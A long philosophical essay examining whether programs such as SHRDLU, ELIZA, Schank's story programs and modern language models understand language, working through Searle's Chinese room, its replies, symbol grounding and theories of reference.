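Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson then developed the idea of a script which, unlike ELIZA's scripts, describes what normally happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Their group's program SAM matched the sentences of a story to the events in a script and filled in what the story left out. If a story says only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left, a program of this kind can answer that John ate lobster.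 Schank and Abelson described SAM as using scripts to understand, and their 1977 book was called *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*.

It was the designers who claimed that these programs understood, based on the programs' answers and paraphrases. Such answers are better evidence than anything ELIZA printed, because the program has to use information that the story did not state. But the programmers had put eating into the restaurant script, so the answer about the lobster is weak evidence of how the program would handle a situation without a script.

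MARGIE was harder to judge, because giving it a sentence mainly changed its internal record. Winograd noted there was no simple way to test whether it had understood. A computer scientist had to inspect the record and decide whether it reflected a correct understanding. John Searle later aimed his Chinese room argument at Schank's programs, though he thought it applied equally to SHRDLU and ELIZA.

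### A missing keyword and an unresolved reference

ELIZA's "I am not sure I understand you fully" and SHRDLU's "I don't understand which pyramid you mean" sound alike, but different changes would prevent them. Adding the word "my" to a message stops ELIZA from printing its line, even if the addition makes the message nonsense. Preventing SHRDLU's reply would require removing two of the pyramids, mentioning one of them first, or saying which one is meant. Any of these would also help a human listener who didn't know which pyramid the speaker meant. The story programs' published demonstrations included no comparable line, so any misunderstanding would have shown only in their answers.

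Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper with the saying that to explain is to explain away. Once someone explains how a program works, he wrote, its "magic crumbles" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". This is true of ELIZA's reports. An observer who knows that ELIZA produces the line when it finds no keyword, by rotating through four replies, learns nothing more from it about comprehension.

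SHRDLU's report also has a fully known cause, but that cause is closely related to comprehension. The program printed the sentence because three objects fitted the phrase and it had no reason to prefer any of them. An observer who can inspect the search doesn't need the report, because the search shows that the program had failed to settle what "the pyramid" referred to. Explaining the reply therefore doesn't remove the evidence that the program didn't understand this phrase.

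### Whether SHRDLU understood anything

If comprehension means correct use, SHRDLU's report is also some evidence that the program can understand phrases of that kind. The report identifies the unclear phrase, and the program interprets the same phrase correctly once the context is clear. SHRDLU's later answers also support its "I understand" replies. The user says that the blue pyramid is theirs, and then that they own blocks that are not red but nothing that supports a pyramid, and SHRDLU replies "I understand" both times. The program can then "go on", in Wittgenstein's terms, as it correctly answers that the user does not own the box, which supports a pyramid because it has one inside, but does own the two things in it.

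SHRDLU prints "I understand" after only some statements. It accepts claims about ownership without checking them, but it checks claims about location against its records. When the user claims that there were five blocks to the left of the box at an earlier point, the program replies that there were only four.

Part of the case against SHRDLU's understanding is that it knew so little. It could work out from the user's statements who owned what, but nothing in the published conversation suggests that it connected owning with buying, lending or stealing. It also knew little about itself. When the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU replies "I don't know", because there is no example on the table. When the user then tells it to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and replies "I can't". Winograd noted that the program could not examine its own procedures, even though these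 determined what it could do.

SHRDLU also had very little information about the person it was talking to, although its reply about the pyramid refers to what "you mean". Winograd illustrated the problem with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". Most people would take "it" to be the bottle. But if the speaker has just asked where the tool box is, "it" is probably the table, because nobody tries to repair a broken Coke bottle. A listener has to work out what the speaker is trying to do, and SHRDLU could do this only in a primitive way. If a user's earlier statements showed that they already knew the answer to a question as SHRDLU had interpreted it, the program chose another interpretation.

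One could reply that these only limit how much the program understood. Someone who knows the rules of chess and nothing else about the game can still understand "Move the bishop", so narrow knowledge may be enough to understand a narrow range of sentences. This reply is reasonable if the question is whether the program used words correctly. It does not show that SHRDLU grasped what "pyramid" means, since every step of the search would work just as well if the programmer had called the objects something else throughout.

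Another problem is that the evidence is mostly one conversation, which Winograd chose himself. He wrote that the conversation did not depend on specially included patterns, so the replies were not simply stored in advance. But many years later he recalled working through it very carefully, line by line. He said the program would probably have handled a question close to one in the conversation, but he had never tried to make it good enough for other people to use. The conversation therefore shows that SHRDLU could produce accurate reports, but not how often it did.

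Winograd already had doubts about such programs in his 1974 lectures, where he drew the lesson from ELIZA that people often read their own ideas of what a program understands into its behaviour. He warned that a good response is an unreliable guide to understanding, because a special-purpose trick may have produced it. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, he went further and argued that computers cannot understand language at all. Part of the argument was that using language involves making commitments to other people, which a computer cannot do. If understanding requires such commitments, SHRDLU did not understand, however accurate its replies were. But this requirement may be too strict, because someone who overhears two strangers talking can understand them without making a commitment to either.

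## Searle's Chinese room and the room's answer to "Do you understand?"

Winograd's early doubts about programs like SHRDLU mostly concerned what their programmers had left out. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that nothing a programmer could add would make a program understand. He used Schank's story programs as his example, but he meant the argument to cover every possible program, including one that conversed as well as a person.

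### The thought experiment and its premises

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then pass in a third batch, with rules that tell him which symbols to send back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions" and the symbols he sends back "answers". Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he can simply read and answer.

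In one of Searle's examples, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate it, most readers will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. In the room, Searle could give that answer in Chinese without knowing that the story was about a restaurant. He finds it "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either.

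Searle argues against a view he calls strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He claims that nothing understands solely because it runs a certain program. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands stories less well in French than in English, and less well still in German. But he says the computer, like his adding machine, has no understanding at all. He does think machines can think, because he counts the brain as a machine, and he allows that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too.

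The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a later version, from 1984, with three premises:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules apply to symbols because of the symbols' shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about the rain.
3. Form alone neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Searle uses the room to support the third premise. David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are formal, form does not guarantee crumbliness and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A running program, like a recipe in use, is a physical process with effects of its own. Searle had already answered that the same program can run on a computer, a set of water pipes or an English speaker with a rulebook, so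 any effects special to one machine come from the machine and not from the program. The parody shows that the third premise needs more support than the difference between rules on paper and thoughts, though it doesn't show that running a program can produce understanding. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the man in the room can tell us.

### Two answers to one question

Nobody in Searle's paper asks the room whether it understands Chinese. If someone passed in a note asking, in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?", the room would answer as a native speaker would, with the Chinese for "Yes, of course". If the same person then called the question through the door in English, the man inside would say "Not a word". Searle's argument depends on rejecting the first report and accepting the second, so he needs a reason for treating them differently.

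One reason is that the man produced the two answers differently. He sent out the Chinese "yes" because the rules required it, and he would have sent out "no" just as readily if they had required that. He didn't know that anyone had asked him a question in Chinese. But he understood the English question and answered it from what he knew about himself. The Chinese note is therefore not his testimony, although this leaves open whether it is anyone else's.

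Evidence beyond the man's own word supports his English answer. He has never learned Chinese. He can't match the Chinese word for "hamburger" to the right picture in a row, or say in English what any of the stories was about. People often misjudge how well they have understood a text, but whether they can read Chinese at all is more like whether they know a country's capital, which they judge fairly accurately.

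Larry Hauser objected that Searle moves too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing". People who understand a language normally know that they do, but perhaps the man in the room understands Chinese without being aware of it. This is possible, but it would be a strange kind of understanding, because it would show only in the Chinese notes he wrote. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously might as well say that the understanding belongs to something other than the man.

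Searle defended his reliance on the man's answer with a general rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he told his critics to "always insist on the first-person point of view", and Daniel Dennett, among others, complained that this leaned towards dualism, the view that minds are something more than physical processes. Even if the rule is sound, it leaves open whose point of view to consult. If there is a point of view behind the Chinese notes, the obvious way to consult it is to ask in Chinese, and the answer is "yes". Searle's critics mostly accept that the man's "no" is excellent evidence about the man, but deny that it is evidence about anything else.

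### Whether something other than the man understands

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

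This answer assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person does too. Jack Copeland disputed this with the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain may solve difficult equations to guide the catch, although the catcher couldn't solve them on paper. Searle could reply that the brain "solves" equations only in a loose sense, as an adding machine "adds". But that reply would rely on a view about what counts as real mental work, so the example of memorising the rulebook would no longer be enough to make his case.

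In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) calls the man who has memorised the rules Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy holds that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two characters take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's case Hyde carries out the program that specifies Jekyll. McCarthy doesn't say what the other conditions are, so he defends the possibility that Jekyll understands without claiming that every fluent program does.

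On McCarthy's account, "you" refers to Jekyll when someone asks the question in Chinese and to Hyde when someone asks it in English, so Jekyll's "yes" and Hyde's "no" could both be true.

David Cole developed this into the virtual mind reply, which holds that running a program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system, as a video game character is distinct from the console that runs the game. Cole imagines the conversation going beyond restaurants. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast. Searle's memories, beliefs and personality don't affect the answers, apart from his willingness to work hard, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else.

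Cole's second example is a rulebook that can answer questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and opinions, and the Chinese and Korean answerers each say they don't know the other's language. Taken at face value, these reports come from two people, and since one person can't both know and not know Korean, neither of them can be the man.

Reports of confusion would also fail to match the man's state. If a Chinese speaker mentions "the pyramid" after a story about three pyramids, the room should send back the Chinese for "Which pyramid do you mean?", as SHRDLU did in English. The man may have found that page of rules easy. With the next message, he may lose his place and become confused, yet send out a note that reports no difficulty. The Chinese reports depend on the conversation and the rules, so an observer can learn almost nothing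 from them about whether the man is confused.

These examples support the claim that if the room understands, the one who understands is not the man, but they don't show that anyone understands. A novelist can write letters from two characters who don't know each other's languages, and nobody concludes that there are two new minds, because the novelist's own understanding explains the letters. But the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, so the understanding must either come from the people who wrote the rules, as Searle thinks, or arise when someone carries out the rules.

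Searle considered the idea of two subsystems in one man. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes the Chinese subsystem as the man sees it. If someone asked it in Chinese what its word for hamburger meant, it would talk about minced beef and buns. Searle says that the systems reply begs the question by insisting that the system understands, but his critics can fairly say the same about his description of what the system knows.

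Both sides also appeal to what seems plausible. The physicist Roger Penrose imagines the population of India carrying out the program together, and finds it very hard to believe that this would create a disembodied understanding that none of them noticed. Cole imagines that the neurons in his brain are conscious, and that each finds it equally hard to believe that together they understand English. The neurons would be wrong, and Cole takes this as a reason not to trust the intuitions of whoever carries out the process. His example doesn't show that the people in India would be wrong too.

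### Harnad's periscope

Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, explains why the man's report might be evidence about the computer after all. Normally, checking whether another being has a mental state would mean becoming that being, but Harnad thinks there is one exception. Some theorists hold that a mental state consists in running the right program and that it makes no difference what runs it. If they are right, anyone can get into the same state as the computer by running the program themselves, and can then check whether they understand. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". The reasoning goes as follows:

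1. Suppose that understanding Chinese consists in running a certain program, whatever the hardware.
2. Then everything that runs the program understands Chinese.
3. Searle runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So understanding Chinese does not consist in running that program.

The argument works against this theory because the theory denies that hardware matters. A defender who says that the computer is the right sort of hardware and Searle the wrong sort has given up the theory. Harnad also dismisses the objection that Searle would be too slow as only a practical problem.

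Harnad acknowledges that the periscope works only if Searle is the whole system, so it fails if part of the system is something other than computation, such as a robot's sensors. Understanding also has to be a conscious state whose presence or absence a person can truthfully report. Harnad says that the force of Searle's argument "depends completely" on this, although Searle did not admit it. If there can be unconscious understanding, the man in the room could have it and still honestly say he doesn't understand. Harnad replies that unconscious understanding makes sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and only briefly. He accepts that someone's fingers may dial a phone number they can't recall, but not that someone could write to a pen pal for a lifetime without consciously understanding the letters.

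The periscope therefore still relies on reports, because someone has to look and say what they found, and that report counts because it comes from a human being. It also faces the systems reply again. John Haugeland argued that Searle asks what it would be like to carry out the operations that make up another mind, not what it would be like to have that mind. If Haugeland is right, the man is the hardware and not the one who understands, so his report is about the wrong thing. Harnad considers a second mind in the man's head a desperate speculation, like those people use to save creationism, but he concedes that Searle's argument is not a proof as long as such a mind is even possible.

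Searle relies even less on the man's report in his answer to the brain simulator reply, which imagines a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle has the man open and close valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. His conclusion depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that intuitions of this kind are a poor guide to science. In their example, someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave.

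### Other minds, and what Searle concedes

In the other minds reply, some of Searle's critics argued that he could know that other people understood Chinese only from their behaviour, so he would have to accept the same behaviour as evidence of understanding in a computer. Searle answers that the issue is what he is attributing to other people when he says that they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that what he is attributing can't be just a computation and its output, because these can occur without the mental state.

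This is a fair response to someone who thinks that understanding is nothing more than producing the right output. It doesn't answer someone who thinks that understanding is something more and that the right output is good evidence of it, which is closer to Turing's position. On the Internet Encyclopedia's reading, he claimed only that we would be justified in crediting a machine with thought if it passed his test, and didn't say what thought is.

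Searle accepts that behaviour can be evidence of a mind. He agrees that if a robot had a simulated human brain and behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw the supposition on learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He credits dogs and monkeys with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as us. In the robot's case, the program would account for the behaviour without a mind, and the causal properties of the robot's materials would make no difference.

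The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle's answer to the other minds reply may be too short. If a being could behave exactly like someone who understands without understanding anything, natural selection could never have favoured real understanding over the imitation, because predators and mates would have treated the two alike. This is less of a problem for Searle than it looks, because evolution may have had no easier way to produce the behaviour than through real understanding. But the argument still makes it hard to say what difference real understanding makes.

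### Insufficient and worthless are different

Readers can draw two conclusions from the Chinese room. The first is that reports, and even whole conversations, are not sufficient for comprehension. A single case of perfect conversation without comprehension would establish this, and the room is such a case if Searle is right about it. The second is that a program's reports are no evidence of comprehension, which a single case can't establish. A wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed it, but it is still evidence of rain because streets are wet more often when it has rained.

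The room can seem to support the stronger conclusion because Searle stipulates that its answers match a native speaker's. Under that stipulation, the room will answer "yes" in Chinese whether or not anything in it understands, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But an observer who meets an unfamiliar machine can't stipulate its answers, and has to examine it to find out whether it can keep up a native speaker's side of the conversation. If machines that comprehend are more likely to manage this than machines that don't, success is evidence of comprehension, and much stronger evidence than a bare "yes".

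Searle's better argument for the stronger conclusion is that once we know a program produced the answers, we no longer need to suppose that anything understood them. However, this works only if running the program is independent of comprehension, which Searle's opponents dispute. McCarthy thinks Jekyll may understand because Hyde is running the program. For him, discovering the program doesn't explain away the understanding, any more than discovering neurons would in a person.

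Invented figures make the difference clear. Suppose that a program which comprehends has a 90% chance of passing a long oral examination, and one which doesn't has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 3. An observer who began by giving a program a 10% chance of comprehending, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise this to 25% after a pass. An observer who began at 1% should move to about 3%. An observer who is certain that no program comprehends began with odds of 0, and

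0 × 3 = 0

so no examination, however long or searching, can move this observer at all. From the room alone, the conclusion that a program's answers are no evidence follows only for someone in this last position.

The argument could justify starting at zero, as Searle might argue, only if it were completely certain. Someone who is 95% convinced by it still has 5% doubt, so evidence can still change their mind, and even Harnad, who defends the argument, says it isn't a proof. The argument also covers only comprehension that comes from the program alone. Searle allows that a machine might understand because of its physical causal powers, so an observer who starts at zero must also be certain that the hardware lacks those powers. Searle was certain of that for water pipes and stones, which he called the wrong kind of stuff.

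Some later writers make a similar distinction. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accept that Searle refuted "logical strong AI", the claim that a program which passes Turing's test must understand, but they deny that his argument affects "empirical strong AI", the claim that someone could program a computer to satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding. Harnad likewise thinks Searle went too far in claiming that the room refuted Turing's test as an indicator of mental states, because everyone already knew the test was fallible.

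### Language models and the missing man

When Searle wrote, programmers worked out a program's rules themselves, but a language model adjusts its own internal numbers during training. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that this change undermines Searle's case. Searle said that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", but a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so the list for "shoe" is closer to the list for "boot" than to the one for "tree". Searle's rulebook had no such representations and only converted one meaningless string into another.

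Searle's argument, however, was never limited to one kind of rulebook. In principle, the man could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and still know no Chinese, and the numbers would be as meaningless to him as the characters. Nonzero's point does change the systems reply. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this reply gives no way to locate or measure the understanding in the system, and that none of the major replies defines understanding. It proposes measuring how far a system generalises beyond what it has memorised. For example, a room that passes as a Chinese speaker must be able to answer arithmetic questions about any numbers. Defenders of the systems reply can now point to particular structures inside a model and ask whether they function as understanding. That still leaves the question of whether a map of how words relate to each other amounts to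 meaning.

Nonzero also separates understanding from the experience of understanding. If the definition includes the experience, we may never know whether a machine understands, so Nonzero proposes saying that a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way a human brain does when a person has that experience. Searle's 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, but by 2010 he described its conclusion as being about consciousness or intentionality, the property of being about something. Whether the definition includes the experience affects how strong the man's "no" is as evidence, because people have special authority about what they consciously experience and much less about how their brains process information.

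Searle's present-day defenders emphasise that what understanding is and how we detect it are separate questions. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, say that a common misreading of the Chinese room confuses the two. They connect Searle with Alexander Lerchner's recent account of an "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a computational description of a physical process as the process itself. For example, a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. In their view, whether a physical system computes depends on someone's choice of which states count as symbols, whereas consciousness belongs to the system itself and depends on living, self-maintaining physical processes or something like them. They don't rule out artificial consciousness.

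In an earlier version of the claim about computation, Searle said that even the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. Critics including Ned Block and Chalmers had already replied that a wall is not a computer, because it would not have gone through the right states if the input had been different. This seems right about walls, although Bishop and Nasuto argue that picking out the relevant states still takes an observer. If Bishop and Nasuto are correct about what the Chinese room shows, it is an argument about what understanding consists in, and it bears on a machine's reports only indirectly, by lowering the odds that a program could comprehend.

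Other recent work is more cautious. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the room to illustrate the limits of symbol manipulation without ruling out machine intelligence. It suggests that people may be projecting their own expectations when they find understanding in language models, but also that they might fail to recognise real understanding if it appeared. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot settle whether language models take part in what Wittgenstein called language games. A model's answers could still count as evidence on this view, since evidence can bear on a question without settling it.

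The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT whether it understood English words. ChatGPT answered, "Yes, I understand English words", and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". When the user then asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT said that it did, and that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". The entry remarks that the system appears to understand that it doesn't understand, and that ChatGPT did not acknowledge having said the opposite a few minutes earlier.

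ChatGPT's two answers resemble those from the Chinese room, but we don't have the same reason to prefer one of them. In Searle's case the "no" came from a man who understood the question and whose ignorance of Chinese anyone could confirm. ChatGPT's "yes" and "no" came from the same system in the same language, and there was nobody inside to ask. A sceptic who quotes the denial as a confession is relying on testimony from a system that the sceptic thinks doesn't understand what it is saying. A believer who quotes the "yes" has to explain why the later "no" doesn't count. The denial also doesn't flatly contradict the "yes", because "in the human sense" leaves room for some other sense in which the "yes" was true.

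Answers of the form "here is your answer, but I don't understand your question" are called "locutionary suicide". The entry argues that a system that gives careful arguments that it understands nothing will not pass Turing's test, and that later models may avoid such statements. Training a model only to stop making these statements would improve its performance on Turing's test without making it any more likely to comprehend anything.

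## Symbol grounding and whether the report itself means anything

Searle's argument is about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. A separate question is whether the words on the notes mean anything apart from what their readers take them to mean. If a machine's words have no such meaning, then "I'm confused" is neither true nor false of the machine, even if it seems apt.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

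In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines having to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so he calls the search a merry-go-round. He considers the task difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, and in his view a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shapes is in this position. People can interpret the program's output, but its meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the symbols in a book.

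Harnad's solution starts from people's ability to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. For this he proposes "iconic" representations, internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. People can also recognise a horse as a horse and not a mule. Iconic representations are not enough for this, because there are too many of them and they blend into each other. Harnad therefore adds "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything people might confuse them with. The word "horse" then names whatever the categorical representation picks out.

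People can then combine grounded words to define others, in sentences of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad's later example, in *Chatting with ChatGPT-4 About Symbol Grounding, Turing Testing, Zombies, Uncomplementable Categories*, is a "peekaboo unicorn", a one-horned horse that disappears whenever anyone looks at it or tries to measure it. Nobody could learn this category from examples, but the definition is clear to anyone for whom its words are grounded. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network and examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions.

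According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic program. He thought that a neural network alone could link names to objects but could not combine the names systematically, while a purely symbolic program could combine its symbols but not link them to anything.

Words about understanding raise the same problem. A dictionary might define "confused" as "unable to understand", "understand" as "grasp the meaning of", and "grasp" as "understand". A system with only these definitions could place all three words correctly in sentences without connecting any of them to an actual case of understanding or confusion.

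### What is lost if the words mean nothing

If the word "confused" is ungrounded for a system, its report "I'm confused" cannot be testimony, because testimony requires the speaker to mean something. The report may still be a symptom of confusion.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that nothing a language model produces has meaning, because a speaker's intentions settle what words mean on a given occasion and language models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her assumes she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to matter more than the obvious interpretation.

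Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can give the trail an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. In their view, output of this kind asserts nothing and so is not testimony, although people may still gain knowledge from it.

Even if a model's words mean nothing, an observer can use a stock phrase such as "I'm confused" as evidence by counting how often it accompanies a wrong answer. No such count exists for a new sentence like "I follow the first two steps of the proof, but I don't see why n has to be even". An observer who can treat that sentence as testimony can use it the first time it appears. Ersatz meaning offers a partial substitute for testimony. The observer can read such sentences as if a competent speaker had written them, check whether the model fails where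 they indicate, and record how often this way of reading them works. This lets the observer judge local comprehension without deciding whether the words mean anything, but not general comprehension, because a system whose words mean nothing has not grasped their meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the right intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. This is true of the vector the model starts from. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the model then generates new vectors that depend on the surrounding words, so it could represent the two kinds of bat differently. This doesn't undermine Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general point that any set of vectors, like any set of sounds, could in principle have many interpretations.

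### The robot and the octopus

An obvious way to ground a machine's words is to give it senses. In the robot reply to the Chinese room, Searle's critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its word for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers it could see and pick up. Searle answered by imagining the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises the answer by saying that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

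Harnad agrees that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would not solve the problem, because most of the problem is picking out the objects that words refer to. But in his proposal the senses also produce icons, which are physical copies of sensory patterns, and a man who only receives symbols is not doing what that part of the robot does. Searle's answer is therefore less convincing against Harnad's robot than against one whose camera feeds a central program. The answer also applies fairly directly to a language model that accepts pictures, since the model receives a picture as numbers and the man could do the arithmetic on those too.

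Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made a similar argument about systems that learn only from text. In their example, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph, and a superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable between them. The octopus knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually cuts the cable and answers messages itself. They meant the example to show that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it.

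They also expected the octopus to be found out if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered a coconut and would have no useful answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's claim insofar as it concerns correct use, although the comparison is not quite fair, because the octopus has overheard only two people and a language model learns from a large part of the text on the internet. Most replies to Bender and Koller are about whether the octopus means anything by "coconut", which is still an open question.

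### Meaning from other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a word can get its meaning from its role among other words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the idea with "and". On this view, someone means conjunction by "and" if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and to infer each claim from "A and B". A language model can learn these inferences without any contact with the world.

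Models can also learn relations that match the structure of things outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, then asked it for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its colour words stand in roughly the same relations to each other as the colours do.

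Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the pattern for "and" also describes an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on. The pattern expresses conjunction only if A and B already express something that could be true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related objection that indefinitely many networks of words are coherent, and something has to determine which of them is about our world. They allow that roles may be enough for words like "and", which don't refer to things.

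"Confused" has a role of this kind too. From "Ana is confused by the instructions" one can infer that she may make a mistake and that explaining them again might help. A model that draws such inferences has learned a good deal about the word. But these inferences don't determine when the model should apply the word to itself, which is what matters when it outputs "I'm confused". Some versions of the theory also count a concept's role in guiding action. On these versions, the model would come closer to meaning confusion if it then treated its own interpretation as doubtful.

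### Reference inherited from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this to a friend. His claim is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the connection comes from the history of the name in Luke's community. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false when they call an elm a beech.

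The text a language model learns from also has such a history. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano, even though it has had no contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's fluent conversation is some evidence that it belongs, but they don't claim to have shown that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

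Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must also intend to keep a word's existing reference. They take this from Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism. He pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some minimal version of such an intention may be necessary. They leave open whether a model can have it, but warn against demanding more of models than of children, who can refer to things without being able to explain reference.

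If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that reference can pass to a model in this way, a model's "confused" may refer to confusion even if the model has never been confused. This would make "I'm confused" meaningful but not reliable. Luke's message is also meaningful, but it would be a poor source of information about Peano's life. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does, and they discuss only the words, but testimony seems to need a speaker who refers.

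### Meaning from a function that can fail

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people use "grounding" for a word's connection to at least five things: what it refers to, sensory representations, other words, a shared understanding between speakers, and a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to what it refers to solves Harnad's problem, because the others just connect one representation to another. A clarification request such as "Which pyramid do you mean?" helps speakers reach a shared understanding, but on their view only if "pyramid" already stands for something.

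A state doesn't represent something just because it reliably correlates with it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't mean fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that most theories require something further, usually that the state has acquired a function through selection or learning. Some neurons in the brain's visual area, for example, have evolved to detect edges. If one of these neurons responds when there is no edge, that is an error, whereas smoke without fire is not, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

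They think language models can meet both conditions. A model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them. Training a model to predict the next piece of text gives it a function that concerns only text. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, and truthfulness is often one of the criteria. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this further training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure to represent the world correctly. They don't claim that such a model understands anything. One difficulty with their argument is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the function might be to produce statements that raters accept.

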